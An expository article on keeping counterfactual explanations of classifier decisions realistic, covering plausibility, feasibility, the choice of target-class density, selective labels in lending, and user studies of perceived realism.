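# Keeping counterfactual explanations realistic: matching the target class and respecting dependence between features

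## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it can describe an impossible case

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for a model to decide it another way. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced both this example and the search procedure that many later methods modify in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about European data protection law and needed a practical alternative to describing a neural network's internal state, which can involve millions of interacting variables that a customer could not use. A counterfactual involves only the facts given to the model and its decision. They hoped it would help people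 understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one next time.

The original case is the *factual* and the changed version is the *counterfactual*. Each is a list of *features*, such as income or age, that the model uses to make its prediction. The outcome the applicant wanted is the *target class*, written $y^+$.

### Searching for the nearest case with a different answer

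In its plainest form the search is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y^+$$

Here $x$ is the factual, $x'$ is a candidate counterfactual with the same features, and $f$ is the model, which stays fixed. The distance $d$ combines all the differences between two cases into a single number. Among the candidates that $f$ assigns to the target class, the search returns the one with the smallest distance from $x$.

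Wachter and colleagues wrote it a little differently, so that the standard tools for training neural networks could solve it:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is a penalty for missing the requested prediction $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to distance. One solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. Because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The next-best results can serve as alternative explanations.

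*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model grants a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. The applicant would qualify with either a salary of $100,000 or a bank balance of $30,000. The change in balance is smaller, both in dollars and as a percentage.

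A counterfactual found by this search can be judged on three properties. *Validity* means that the model predicts the target class for it. *Proximity* is how small the total change is, and *sparsity* is how few features change. In *counterfactuals*, the paper on their software package of that name, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) measure proximity with the Gower distance, which is the average difference across all features. The difference in a numerical feature is divided by that feature's range in the data, while a categorical feature scores 0 if it is the same and 1 if it differs. For sparsity, they count the changed features. Sparse counterfactuals tend to be proximate too, since a case with few changes usually stays close to the original. Proximity conflicts with validity, because a case very similar to the original tends to get a very similar prediction.

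The formula can encourage sparsity only through the choice of $d$. Euclidean distance favours small changes spread over every feature, while Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, favours changing only a few features.

### The teenager with ten years of work

Suppose a bank's model uses two features, age and years of full-time work, and approves anyone whose age plus three times their years of work is at least 48. Suppose also that nobody can work full time before age 16. An 18-year-old who has never had a job applies and scores 18, so the model rejects the application.

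The nearest valid counterfactual, by Manhattan distance in years, is an eighteen-year-old with ten years of full-time work. It does well on validity (it scores exactly 48), proximity (it lies at a distance of 10) and sparsity (it changes one feature), but it describes someone who started full-time work at eight.

The bank has many eighteen-year-old applicants and many with ten years of work experience, so this case would pass a check that each feature lies within its normal range. The problem is the combination of the two values. Rescaling the features, for example by counting a year of work as a bigger change than a year of age, does not help. With this model and this kind of distance, the search puts the whole change into one feature (ties aside), so the only other answer rescaling can produce is a 48-year-old who has never worked.

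Something similar happened in the first results that Wachter and colleagues published. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, an entrance exam score and the grade-point average before law school, and asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. Race was coded 0 or 1 in the data, but the search returned values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed this but left a subtler problem. For one student with an exam score of 36 and a grade-point average of 3.9, the corrected counterfactual raised the exam score to 38.2 but lowered the grade-point average to 1.2, which is close to failing. The answer became sensible, at 32.3 and 3.8, only after they divided each feature by its standard deviation. That worked on this dataset, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will work on others, because scaling each feature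 separately doesn't account for how features vary together.

A counterfactual can be close to the original case and still be unrealistic. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, compare two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. A real recording with the other label was at a distance of 38.29 from the original. A synthetic one from the Wachter search was at a distance of only 3.88, but it contained a spike that put it outside the distribution of the data. They doubt that ordinary users would find either one convincing. They also cite work by Laugel and colleagues in which, for some methods, as many as 36% of counterfactuals fell outside the distribution.

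### Density and the data manifold

Each past applicant can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with age along the bottom and years of work up the side. Some areas of the chart have many dots and others have none. *Density*, written $p(x)$, is how closely packed the dots are around a point $x$. It is zero at eighteen years old and ten years of work, even though many applicants are eighteen and many others have worked for ten years.

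*Conditional density* is the same quantity for a chosen subgroup. The most important one for counterfactuals is $p(x \mid y^+)$, the density among cases that truly belong to the target class, here borrowers who repaid. An area of the chart can contain many applicants but hardly any who repaid.

The *data manifold* is the populated part of the chart. In the loan example, it is the wedge of people whose years of work are possible for their age. A manifold is strictly a smooth surface, and researchers borrow the word because real data with hundreds of features tend to occupy a thin sheet in an otherwise empty space. Most authors use the term loosely for any region where the data density is not negligible.

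Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, use a chart like this to argue against choosing the nearest counterfactual. They mark four valid counterfactuals for one refused case. The first is the closest but lies where there is almost no data. The second is far enough from the decision boundary that the model classifies it with some confidence, but it also has no real cases around it. The third and fourth both lie among real cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the fourth, although it is further away than the third, because an unbroken path of real cases connects it to the refused case.

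Moving a counterfactual onto the manifold takes it farther from the factual. In the loan example, the impossible teenager was at a distance of 10, while the nearest point that a real person could occupy, a 24-year-old with eight years of work, is at 14. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, treats this as unavoidable because the target class generally occupies a different region from the factual, and a counterfactual cannot be close to both.

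### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The classic examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to see, which a classifier then assigns to an absurd category. They are made by finding the smallest change that alters the prediction, which Wachter and colleagues recognized as "a counterfactual by a different name". They warned that a counterfactual should come from a possible world at least as much as from a close one, because the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

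The loan example shows why an impossible case is a weak basis for an explanation. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match recorded outcomes, and there are no recorded outcomes for eighteen-year-olds with ten years of work. A second model could follow the same rule as the first but reject anyone who started working before sixteen. The two models would make the same decision for every applicant the bank has had or will have, so no amount of data could show which is better. Only the first would approve the impossible teenager, and that approval is an accident of how the model extends beyond its data.

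The problem is worse with images. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains that the space of possible images is vast, the training images fill a tiny part of it, and images of different classes lie far apart. A search for a nearby input with another label will therefore most likely end at one unlike anything in the training data. He thinks the problem is milder for tabular data, partly because the features depend on each other in simpler ways and partly because sparse changes often leave those dependencies intact. The second reason looks weak, because in the teenager's case the sparse change is what breaks the link between age and work.

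Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben's account builds on the view that they fall in regions with little or no data. He also reports a rival view, from Ilyas and colleagues, that the model has learned patterns in the training data that are predictive but that people don't use. If they are right, the model's answer on an altered photograph is not arbitrary. For combinations that cannot occur, like the teenager's, the lack of data is enough of an explanation.

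Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent and differ only in what the features mean, because one can explain a change in salary to a person but not a change in four thousand pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds give the same answers, and upper limits on how far apart the answers can otherwise be. Freiesleben rejects the equivalence, arguing that an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual does not, so a model that never made a mistake would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't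 help with the impossible teenager, because nobody can say what the correct decision would be and so the model's decision can't be called a mistake.

The problem persists. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, a July 2026 paper on image models, begins by noting that an adversarial image often meets both the validity and proximity requirements, so a search for an explanation can produce an adversarial attack instead.

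### Plausible, actionable, feasible

Three words for a "realistic" counterfactual are easy to run together. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could be a real case of the target class. It is *actionable* if it changes only what may be changed, and only in a permitted direction: birthplace stays fixed, age goes up and never down. It is *feasible* if this particular person could get there from where they are now. The eighteen-year-old applicant gives an example of each combination that matters:

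| Counterfactual | Distance | Actionable | Plausible | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18, 10 years of work | 10 | yes | no | no |
| Age 24, 8 years of work | 14 | yes | yes | no |
| Age 25½, 7½ years of work | 15 | yes | yes | yes |

All three are valid. The first passes as actionable because age stays the same and years of work are allowed to rise. The second could well be a real customer of the bank, someone who left school at 16 and has worked ever since. But our applicant has no work history at 18 and can have at most six years by 24, so she will never be that person. If she starts work today and keeps working, she crosses the threshold at 25 and a half.

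Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, make nearly the same distinctions. They define a feasible counterfactual as one that respects both the limits on what may change and the known causal constraints, and they state explicitly that feasibility does not include plausibility. Other authors use the terms more loosely. Poyiadzi and colleagues call a path "feasible" when it runs through dense data, which is closer to plausibility. Keane and colleagues found "plausible" used to mean close to the original, changing the right features, faithful to the distribution, or taken from the training data. A claim that a method produces plausible or feasible counterfactuals therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition its authors used.

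### Explaining a decision and advising a person

A refused applicant may want to know why the model refused her, or what she can do about it. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) separate these two questions, and one of their examples shows that a counterfactual can answer the first without helping with the second. A PhD student from the Middle East is refused a visa to attend a conference in the United States, while students from other countries with the same field and a similar record get one. The counterfactual "Had you been born elsewhere, you would have got the visa" is plausible, since such people exist. It is a highly informative explanation and may well give the student grounds to complain, but it is useless as advice because the student cannot change where they were born.

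Conversely, someone can take a series of feasible actions and end up with a profile so unusual that the model's prediction for it deserves little confidence. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that a loan applicant might do as the bank suggested, get the loan, and then default.

Even when a counterfactual describes a good end state, it doesn't show how to get there. In the example with the $75,000 salary, the search gave $100,000 as the salary that would win the loan. Karimi and colleagues add that people saving for a home put aside 30% of what they earn. A raise to $85,000 would then add $3,000 in savings, and together these changes would reach the threshold. Someone who followed the counterfactual would aim for a salary $15,000 higher than necessary. The search makes this error because it treats salary and savings as *independently manipulable*, meaning that one can change while the other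 stays the same.

Wachter and colleagues knew they were assuming that features are independent, and they defended this on the grounds that counterfactuals can help people check their own records for mistakes. If a clerk has typed in the wrong income, correcting it changes only that entry, so independent features are the right model for this purpose. The defence does not extend to giving advice. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, accordingly regard counterfactuals without a causal model as tools mainly for auditing and debugging. They add that even a correct causal model would not settle what to tell a given applicant, because a change that is possible for one person, such as earning 10% more, may be impossible for another.

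## Choosing the distribution a counterfactual should match

Any comparison with real applicants would rule out the eighteen-year-old with ten years of work, because no group of applicants contains anyone like that. Whether a less absurd counterfactual looks realistic depends on the group it is compared with. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives an example from house prices. A model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone would raise the valuation above that figure. The altered house is fairly close to the houses in the data as a whole, since it differs from a real house in only one number. But houses valued above £500,000 also tend to have more floor space, so it looks unrealistic when compared only with them.

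Researchers compare counterfactuals with four different distributions, often under the single name of plausibility.

The simplest choice is the distribution of all the data, $p(x)$. *P²CE* (De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) fits an isolation forest to the whole dataset and rejects any counterfactual that the forest flags as an outlier. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that flags a case when a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) defines plausibility as high likelihood under the distribution that generated the dataset, without reference to the target class.

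The class-conditional density, $p(x \mid y^+)$, describes how features are distributed among cases that truly belong to the target class. The joint density, $p(x, y^+)$, measures how common it is for a case to have features $x$ and belong to the target class. It equals the class-conditional density multiplied by the target class's share of all cases.

The last candidate is $p(x \mid f(x) = y^+)$, the density among cases that the model assigns to the target class, rightly or wrongly.

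### A rare class beside a common one

A small example shows how the four differ. Suppose that the model uses a single score, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 within each class. The common class contains 95% of people and has a mean score of 0, while the target class contains the other 5% and has a mean score of 3. The most accurate model puts its boundary at about 2.48, where a person is equally likely to belong to either class. This is well above 1.5, the midpoint between the two means, because the common class is nineteen times as large and even its upper tail holds many people.

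Someone with a score of 0 asks for a counterfactual. Two candidates are 2.5, just across the boundary, and 3, the centre of the target class:

| Density | At 2.5 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, $p(x)$ | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Joint, $p(x, y^+)$ | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| True members of the class, $p(x \mid y^+)$ | 0.352 | 0.399 |
| Cases the model assigns to the class, $p(x \mid f(x) = y^+)$ | 0.833 | 0.588 |

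Values can be compared only within a row. By the overall density, a borderline case is more realistic than the most typical member of the target class, because 49% of the people who score 2.5 belong to the common class. The overall density falls steadily from 0 outwards, with no second peak at 3, so a search for the densest valid point would stop at the boundary. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, reject $p(x)$ because a dense region may belong to the class that the person is trying to leave.

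Van Looveren and Klaise saw the same thing with handwritten digits. They started from a 5 and penalised images that looked unlike digits in general. The search returned an image that the model classified as a 3 but that still looked much more like a 5. When they added a term that pulled the image towards typical members of another class, the search produced a recognisable 6 but changed more pixels.

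Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

$$p(x \mid y^+) = \frac{p(x)\, p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+)}$$

The factor $p(y^+ \mid x)$ is the share of people with features $x$ who belong to the target class, and $p(y^+)$ is a constant, here 0.05. Between 2.5 and 3, the overall density falls by 29%, but the share rises from 51% to 83%, so their product increases. The share is one half at the optimal boundary between two classes and increases as one moves into the target class, so this factor pushes counterfactuals away from the boundary.

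Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, use this formula to argue that a search should maximise $p(x \mid y^+)$. They distinguish an unrealistic counterfactual, such as a digit that resembles no normal 4, from an ambiguous one, such as a digit that could be either a 4 or a 9. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat realism and lack of ambiguity as separate requirements. They call a counterfactual plausible if it lies on the data manifold, discriminative if it also lies away from regions where the classes overlap, and connected if it has a neighbour that the model assigns to the target class. Class-conditional density combines realism and lack of ambiguity in one number,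 which is convenient for a search, but a low value doesn't show which of the two is missing.

Conditioning on the target class doesn't always move the densest valid counterfactual away from the boundary. If the target class had its centre at 1 instead of 3, the optimal boundary would move to 3.44. Most members of the class would then fall on the wrong side of it, and the valid point with the highest class-conditional density would again be on the boundary. With these class sizes and spreads, conditioning makes a difference only when the two centres are at least 2.43 apart.

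The table's bottom row follows the same pattern as its top row. This holds in general because, among cases that the model assigns to the target class, $p(x \mid f(x) = y^+)$ is $p(x)$ divided by a constant, so it ranks valid counterfactuals in the same order as the overall density. Sorting the data by the model's yes-or-no answers discards the information that a score of 3 is a much clearer case than 2.5. Weighting each case by the model's predicted probability keeps that information, and if the probabilities are accurate, the result equals $p(x \mid y^+)$. Schut and colleagues do this by using the model's output as their estimate of $p(y^+ \mid x)$.

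### Two definitions

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define a counterfactual $x'$ as plausible if

$$x' \sim p(x \mid y^+)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "is distributed as", so a plausible counterfactual behaves like a random draw from the target class.

Taken literally, this is a requirement on a method rather than on any one counterfactual. In the example, scores of 3 and 5.5 could both be draws from the target class, although 5.5 would be very rare. Judging a single counterfactual therefore requires a cut-off, while testing whether a method meets the definition requires a collection of counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) tests collections using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a set of counterfactuals with a set of real cases. With the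 paper's settings, the true value of this measure is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The two kinds of test can disagree. A method that always returned 3 would achieve the highest possible density each time, but its results as a group would look nothing like the target class, whose members vary. If a method instead drew its counterfactuals from the target class, about 30% of them would be invalid, because about 30% of the class scores below 2.48. When classes overlap like this, no method can both match the target class exactly and always return a valid counterfactual.

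The definition also doesn't refer to the factual, so a randomly chosen borrower who repaid would be a plausible counterfactual for every refused applicant, however little the two had in common. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore add a separate penalty to their search to keep the counterfactual close to the factual.

Making a counterfactual more realistic can move it much further from the factual. Schut and colleagues adapted their method from an adversarial attack. Their counterfactuals scored better on realism than the attack's, but lay about twice as far from the factual on two tabular datasets and 2.7 times as far on handwritten digits. Němeček and colleagues looked at one refused applicant in a German credit dataset. Several methods that aim for plausibility proposed a loan at least a year shorter, or one for less than a third of the amount, and each changed at least five features. Their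 own method, which balances likelihood against distance, changed one feature. They conclude that a counterfactual chosen for plausibility alone can be hard to achieve because it is so far from the factual.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, build proximity into the definition. In the notation used here, a counterfactual is *δ-plausible* if it solves

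$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y^+ \;\text{ and }\; p(x', y^+) \ge \delta$$

Of all the valid cases with a density of at least $\delta$, this picks the one nearest to the factual. It applies to a single case and takes the starting point into account. But it guarantees only a minimum density, and the nearest acceptable case will often barely meet it. In the example, the class-conditional density is 0.349 at the boundary, and its maximum is 0.399. For the person with a score of 0, any threshold on that density below 0.349 would therefore give the same counterfactual as the plain search, on the boundary.

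The formal definition uses the joint density, whereas the version Artelt and Hammer propose for computation uses a density estimated separately for each class. Both rank cases within a class identically, but a fixed threshold $\delta$ is much harder for a rare class to meet under the joint density. With $\delta = 0.02$ in the example, every score within 2.4 of the common class's centre passes. No score passes in the target class, not even at its centre, because the joint density there never exceeds 0.01995.

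A typical member of a small class is as realistic as a typical member of a large one. A small class does offer fewer real cases to support any claim about it, which could be a reason for the stricter bar, but that concerns the amount of evidence rather than realism. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) also seem to have read the definition as independent of class size. In *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, they credit the formulation to Artelt and Hammer but write the constraint as $p(x' \mid y^+) \ge \delta$.

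### Why matching the class should make a counterfactual realistic

The case for matching the target class is that the counterfactual then combines feature values that occur together, looks familiar because it is typical of the class, and resembles people who really did get the outcome. Papers usually give this case in a sentence or two.

The claim about combinations is the most secure, because a combination that never occurs in the data as a whole, like the teenager's age and work history, can't occur in the target class either. But the claim covers only which values have occurred together so far, not why, so they may not stay together when somebody changes one of them.

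Schut and colleagues argue that counterfactuals that are likely under the training data will seem familiar to users, and therefore realistic. They add that the data should come from the target class, because a tiny house in a cheap area would not be a realistic example of an expensive one. The link between likelihood and familiarity is a psychological claim, which they support by citing earlier methods built on similar ideas. They chose not to ask people, saying that human evaluation is difficult at scale, and scored realism with neural networks instead.

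Only ratings by people can show whether density matches what they find plausible. A refused applicant has never seen the bank's records and judges by the people she knows. In the 95/5 example, she would meet more people who score 2.5 than 3, so the borderline case might well seem more familiar to her.

The resemblance to successful people is the most persuasive part of the argument because it seems to imply feasibility as well. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues explain plausibility by saying that applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles similar to those of people who repaid their loans. The reasoning is that if others have such a profile, it must be possible to have it, and having it should lead to repayment.

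Neither conclusion follows. The 24-year-old with eight years of work is a realistic borrower, but the eighteen-year-old applicant can never become that person.

The probability of repayment, $p(y^+ \mid x)$, describes people who acquired the features $x$ in the ordinary course of life. Somebody who acquires them to get a loan may turn out differently. Suppose that borrowers with a landline telephone repay more often because they tend to stay at one address for a long time. An applicant who installs a landline looks more like a good borrower but is no better able to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this the difference between acceptance and improvement, and regard advice that brings only acceptance as advice to fool the model. Their remedy requires causal knowledge, which no density contains.

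Matching a counterfactual to the target class is a fairly good reason to expect it to be plausible, but a poor reason to expect it to be feasible. Matching does rule out combinations of feature values that nobody has ever had, so an applicant is probably better off with it than without it.

### Who counts as a member of the target class

All of this assumes that we know who belongs to the target class. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the outcome is missing for everyone it refused. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. It also cites research on lending which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair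 an algorithm is for all applicants.

For counterfactuals, the consequence is that the bank can estimate only the distribution of people who repaid *and whom it had accepted*. If past decisions depended only on the recorded features, this is

$$p(x \mid y^+, \text{accepted}) \;\propto\; p(x \mid y^+)\, p(\text{accepted} \mid x)$$

The target class has the fewest examples of the kinds of applicants the bank used to reject most often. If employees and self-employed people each make up half of the applicants who would repay, but the bank used to accept 80% of the employees and only 20% of the self-employed, its records of repaid loans will contain four employees for every self-employed borrower. Compared with those records, a self-employed applicant with sound finances looks unusual for a good borrower, and the nearest "plausible" counterfactual may involve giving up her business and finding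 a job.

Lenders have procedures for filling in the missing outcomes, known as *reject inference*. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that these procedures work, for example, by giving more weight to some of the recorded cases or by extrapolating from them. The simplest alternative is to treat the accepted applicants as representative of all applicants. Reweighting can correct the four-to-one ratio in the example if the bank knows its past acceptance rates. It can't account for a kind of applicant the bank has never accepted, because there are no cases to weight. Extrapolating to those applicants relies on a pattern that nobody has checked for them.

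Repayment is at least an event, but in other datasets the label records somebody's decision, so the target class consists of the people the decision-makers favoured. These two kinds of label are easy to confuse. *Counterfactual Training* describes the target class as people who repaid, but one of its illustrations labels the classes "loan withheld" and "loan provided". If loan officers used to prefer applicants from certain neighbourhoods, people who got loans will typically live there, and a counterfactual that matches this class will tend to move the applicant there too.

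The overall density avoids these difficulties because it needs no outcomes and can include every applicant the bank has refused. Sorting cases by the model's predictions avoids them too. Van Looveren and Klaise argue for matching the target class, but in practice they use the model to label an unlabelled sample. The sample can then include people whose outcome nobody knows, but the model's mistakes and any bias it learned from its training labels become part of the standard for what is realistic. This standard still comes from real cases sorted by the model, which differ from the distribution the model itself has learned.

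Some papers switch between true and predicted labels without comment. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) define a plausible counterfactual by its density given the true label, then train their method on images grouped by the classifier's predicted label. The two groupings are the same if the model never errs. Artelt and Hammer prove that for such a model their definition doesn't need the requirement $f(x') = y^+$, because every case dense enough to qualify already meets it. The switch probably changes little on handwritten digits, where Schut and colleagues' classifiers were right 98.5% of the time. But when the target class is rare, the switch can matter even if accuracy is high. The best possible model in the 95/5 example is right about 98% of the time, yet 15% of the people it assigns to the target class don't belong there.

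## What people judge plausible and feasible

Those who argue for matching the target class assume that readers will find a high-density counterfactual realistic, but few researchers have checked. Of the 100 studies that Keane and colleagues surveyed in 2021, 21% included a user evaluation, and only 7% used one to compare methods.

The experiments so far vary more than how typical a counterfactual is of the target class. When participants prefer the more realistic counterfactual, they may only be rejecting one that would be unrealistic in any class, which a check against the overall density $p(x)$ would also catch. To test class matching separately, an experiment would need pairs of counterfactuals that have the same $p(x)$ but differ in how typical they are of the target class.

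### Houses that look real

In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether density makes a counterfactual look real. Their example of an unrealistic counterfactual is the teenager with ten years of full-time work. They trained a neural network to sort German house listings into eight price ranges, then searched for altered versions of a house that the network would put in a different range. They generated one set of counterfactuals with the Wachter search, adapted to handle categories such as the type of heating. For the other set, they added a reward for density, measured with a kernel density estimate, which is roughly a smoothed count of nearby listings.

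Each of 46 students rated ten houses in the area where they were studying, on scales from 0 (not real, not typical) to 3. The ten houses came at random from the two sets of counterfactuals, actual listings, and fake houses made by drawing each feature independently.

| Houses | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Actual listings | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Counterfactuals with the density term | 1.78 | 1.32 |
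| Counterfactuals from the plain search | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Fake houses | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The density term significantly improved both ratings, and the students judged the resulting houses about as realistic as actual listings. However, they gave even the actual listings only slightly more than half the maximum score.

The improvement in realism is small compared with the change in density. In the median pair, the density-guided counterfactual was about 550 times as dense as its plain-search counterpart, and realism rose by 0.28 points. The plain search changed a median of three of the thirteen features, while the density-guided search changed six. The plain search's counterfactuals were already closer to the actual listings than to the fakes, probably because they kept most of a real house's features. That fits Freiesleben's suggestion that sparse changes often preserve the links between features.

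The density term may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the two searches also measured the distance between categories differently. The significance test assumes that the ratings are independent, but each student gave ten.

The density estimate covered houses in all eight price ranges, so the experiment tests closeness to data in general. In one published example, a house worth €200,000 to €350,000 moves into the €600,000 to €800,000 range by gaining seven square metres, two parking spaces, floor heating and a renovation. One can easily believe that the altered house exists. Matching the target class would address whether houses like it typically cost more than €600,000, which the density term did not.

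The students also compared original houses with their counterfactuals. In 63% of the paired comparisons, they agreed more strongly for the density-guided version that the two houses differed in exactly the variables that explain the price difference. In 63%, they also agreed more strongly for that version that the houses differed in too many variables. They seem to have found the longer explanation better at explaining the price difference but too long, though Förster and colleagues report both results as significant only at the 10% level.

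In a follow-up paper, *User-centric explainable AI*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2022) again found that users rated counterfactuals from their method as more realistic and typical than those from existing methods, and this time also as more feasible. This gives some support to the claim that realism and perceived feasibility go together. But their method aims at several qualities at once, including small changes, so we can't tell from the higher feasibility ratings what density contributed.

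Experts can also try to tell real cases from altered ones. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added elements such as diagnoses and procedures to patient records, then asked a licensed expert to tell 50 altered records from 50 originals. The expert was right 45% of the time, about the same as guessing. However, the altered records were used as extra training data rather than as explanations, and a single expert can't represent the profession. The expert also judged only whether a record was original, and an altered record can seem original without being typical of patients who need the medicine in question.

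### Explanations of one's own shopping

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, asked 20 people about their own card payments, whereas the students and the expert had judged cases unrelated to them. A recommender used each person's payments over a year to rank shops for cash-back offers. A counterfactual named the shops the person would have had to avoid for a recommended shop to rank lower. Some versions of the search for counterfactuals also considered how likely the altered shopping history was, using the same kind of likelihood model that Němeček and colleagues had used for credit applications.

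The respondents rated how much sense each explanation made on a scale from 1 to 6, and every version averaged above 4. When the search only had to lower the recommended shop's score, they rated the version without the likelihood model significantly higher than either version with it. When the search had to push the shop down five places in the ranking, the likelihood model made no detectable difference to their ratings.

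Length may explain this, since respondents said they preferred shorter lists. The best-rated version named 3.0 shops on average, while the two rival versions that used a likelihood model named 3.4 and 3.5. The likelihood model described customers in general, so the experiment did not test class matching. It does show that keeping explanations close to the data can lengthen them enough to outweigh the gain in how sensible they seem.

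In the house study, by contrast, students rated the explanations with twice as many changes as more suitable. This may be because the plain search's answers were odder to begin with. Removing three shops from a year of shopping still leaves an ordinary year, so a likelihood model has little to correct, whereas changing three features of a house can produce something that a local student recognises as wrong.

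### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

The best sign that people think in terms of the target class comes from a study in which they made counterfactuals instead of judging them. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed computer science students images that a neural network had misclassified, told them the correct class, and asked them to edit each image to help the network classify it correctly. Forty-two students edited 50 handwritten digits each, and another five edited 30 rough sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. Four counterfactual methods, including the Wachter search and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided method, then edited the same images.

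The students made far larger changes than the methods that look for small edits. When the network had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, the students drew rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels. Half of the students working on digits were told to make the smallest change possible. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than those of the plain search.

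The students' edits also moved towards typical members of the right class. Their digits were the most similar to *prototypes* of that class, meaning its most representative examples. The network's average confidence in the students' digits was 0.94, against 0.66 for the best of the four algorithms. Their outlier score, which ignores class and is higher for more ordinary digits, was 0.06, between 0.04 for the plain search and 0.08 for the prototype-guided method. A method called Revise, which searches with a generative model, had the best outlier score (0.32) but the lowest confidence (0.33), so a digit can be close to the data without clearly belonging to a class.

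Part of this finding may come from Delaney and colleagues averaging all the students' versions of an image into one before scoring it. Averaging smooths out the quirks of each person's drawing, so it may well have made the edits look more typical than they were. It can't have inflated the size of the edits, because an average is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average.

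The task also led people towards prototypes. A misread 5 is already a 5, and the students had to make it a clearer one. Most counterfactuals start from a case that does, or may, belong to a different class from the target. A refused loan applicant, for example, may really be unlikely to repay. Delaney and colleagues also don't mention giving the students any feedback from the network during editing, and without it nobody could have found the smallest change that would correct the network's answer. They conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble prototypes, but they never asked anyone to choose between counterfactuals. The study shows what people produce when they correct a mistake, which is weaker evidence about what they would accept as an explanation from a bank.

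### Computed scores and people's ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, computed seven common scores for 85 finished counterfactuals and checked which scores tracked people's ratings. The counterfactuals concerned whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. The 167 participants rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five ratings into one measure of overall quality.

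With the three datasets pooled, only the *trust score* correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This score divides a counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the class the model assigns it to, so it is high when the counterfactual is much closer to the target class than to any other. Correlations with overall quality were below 0.1 for the average distance from the nearest real cases of any class, the number of changed features, and the total size of the change. At first sight, this seems to support matching the target class.

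The support is thin, however. A correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The link also appears to come largely from the obesity data, the only dataset for which Liedeker and colleagues single out the trust score. For heart disease, no score correlated significantly with any rating. One of the seven scores takes account of class by multiplying the probabilities that two separate classifiers give to the target class, yet its correlation was also below 0.1.

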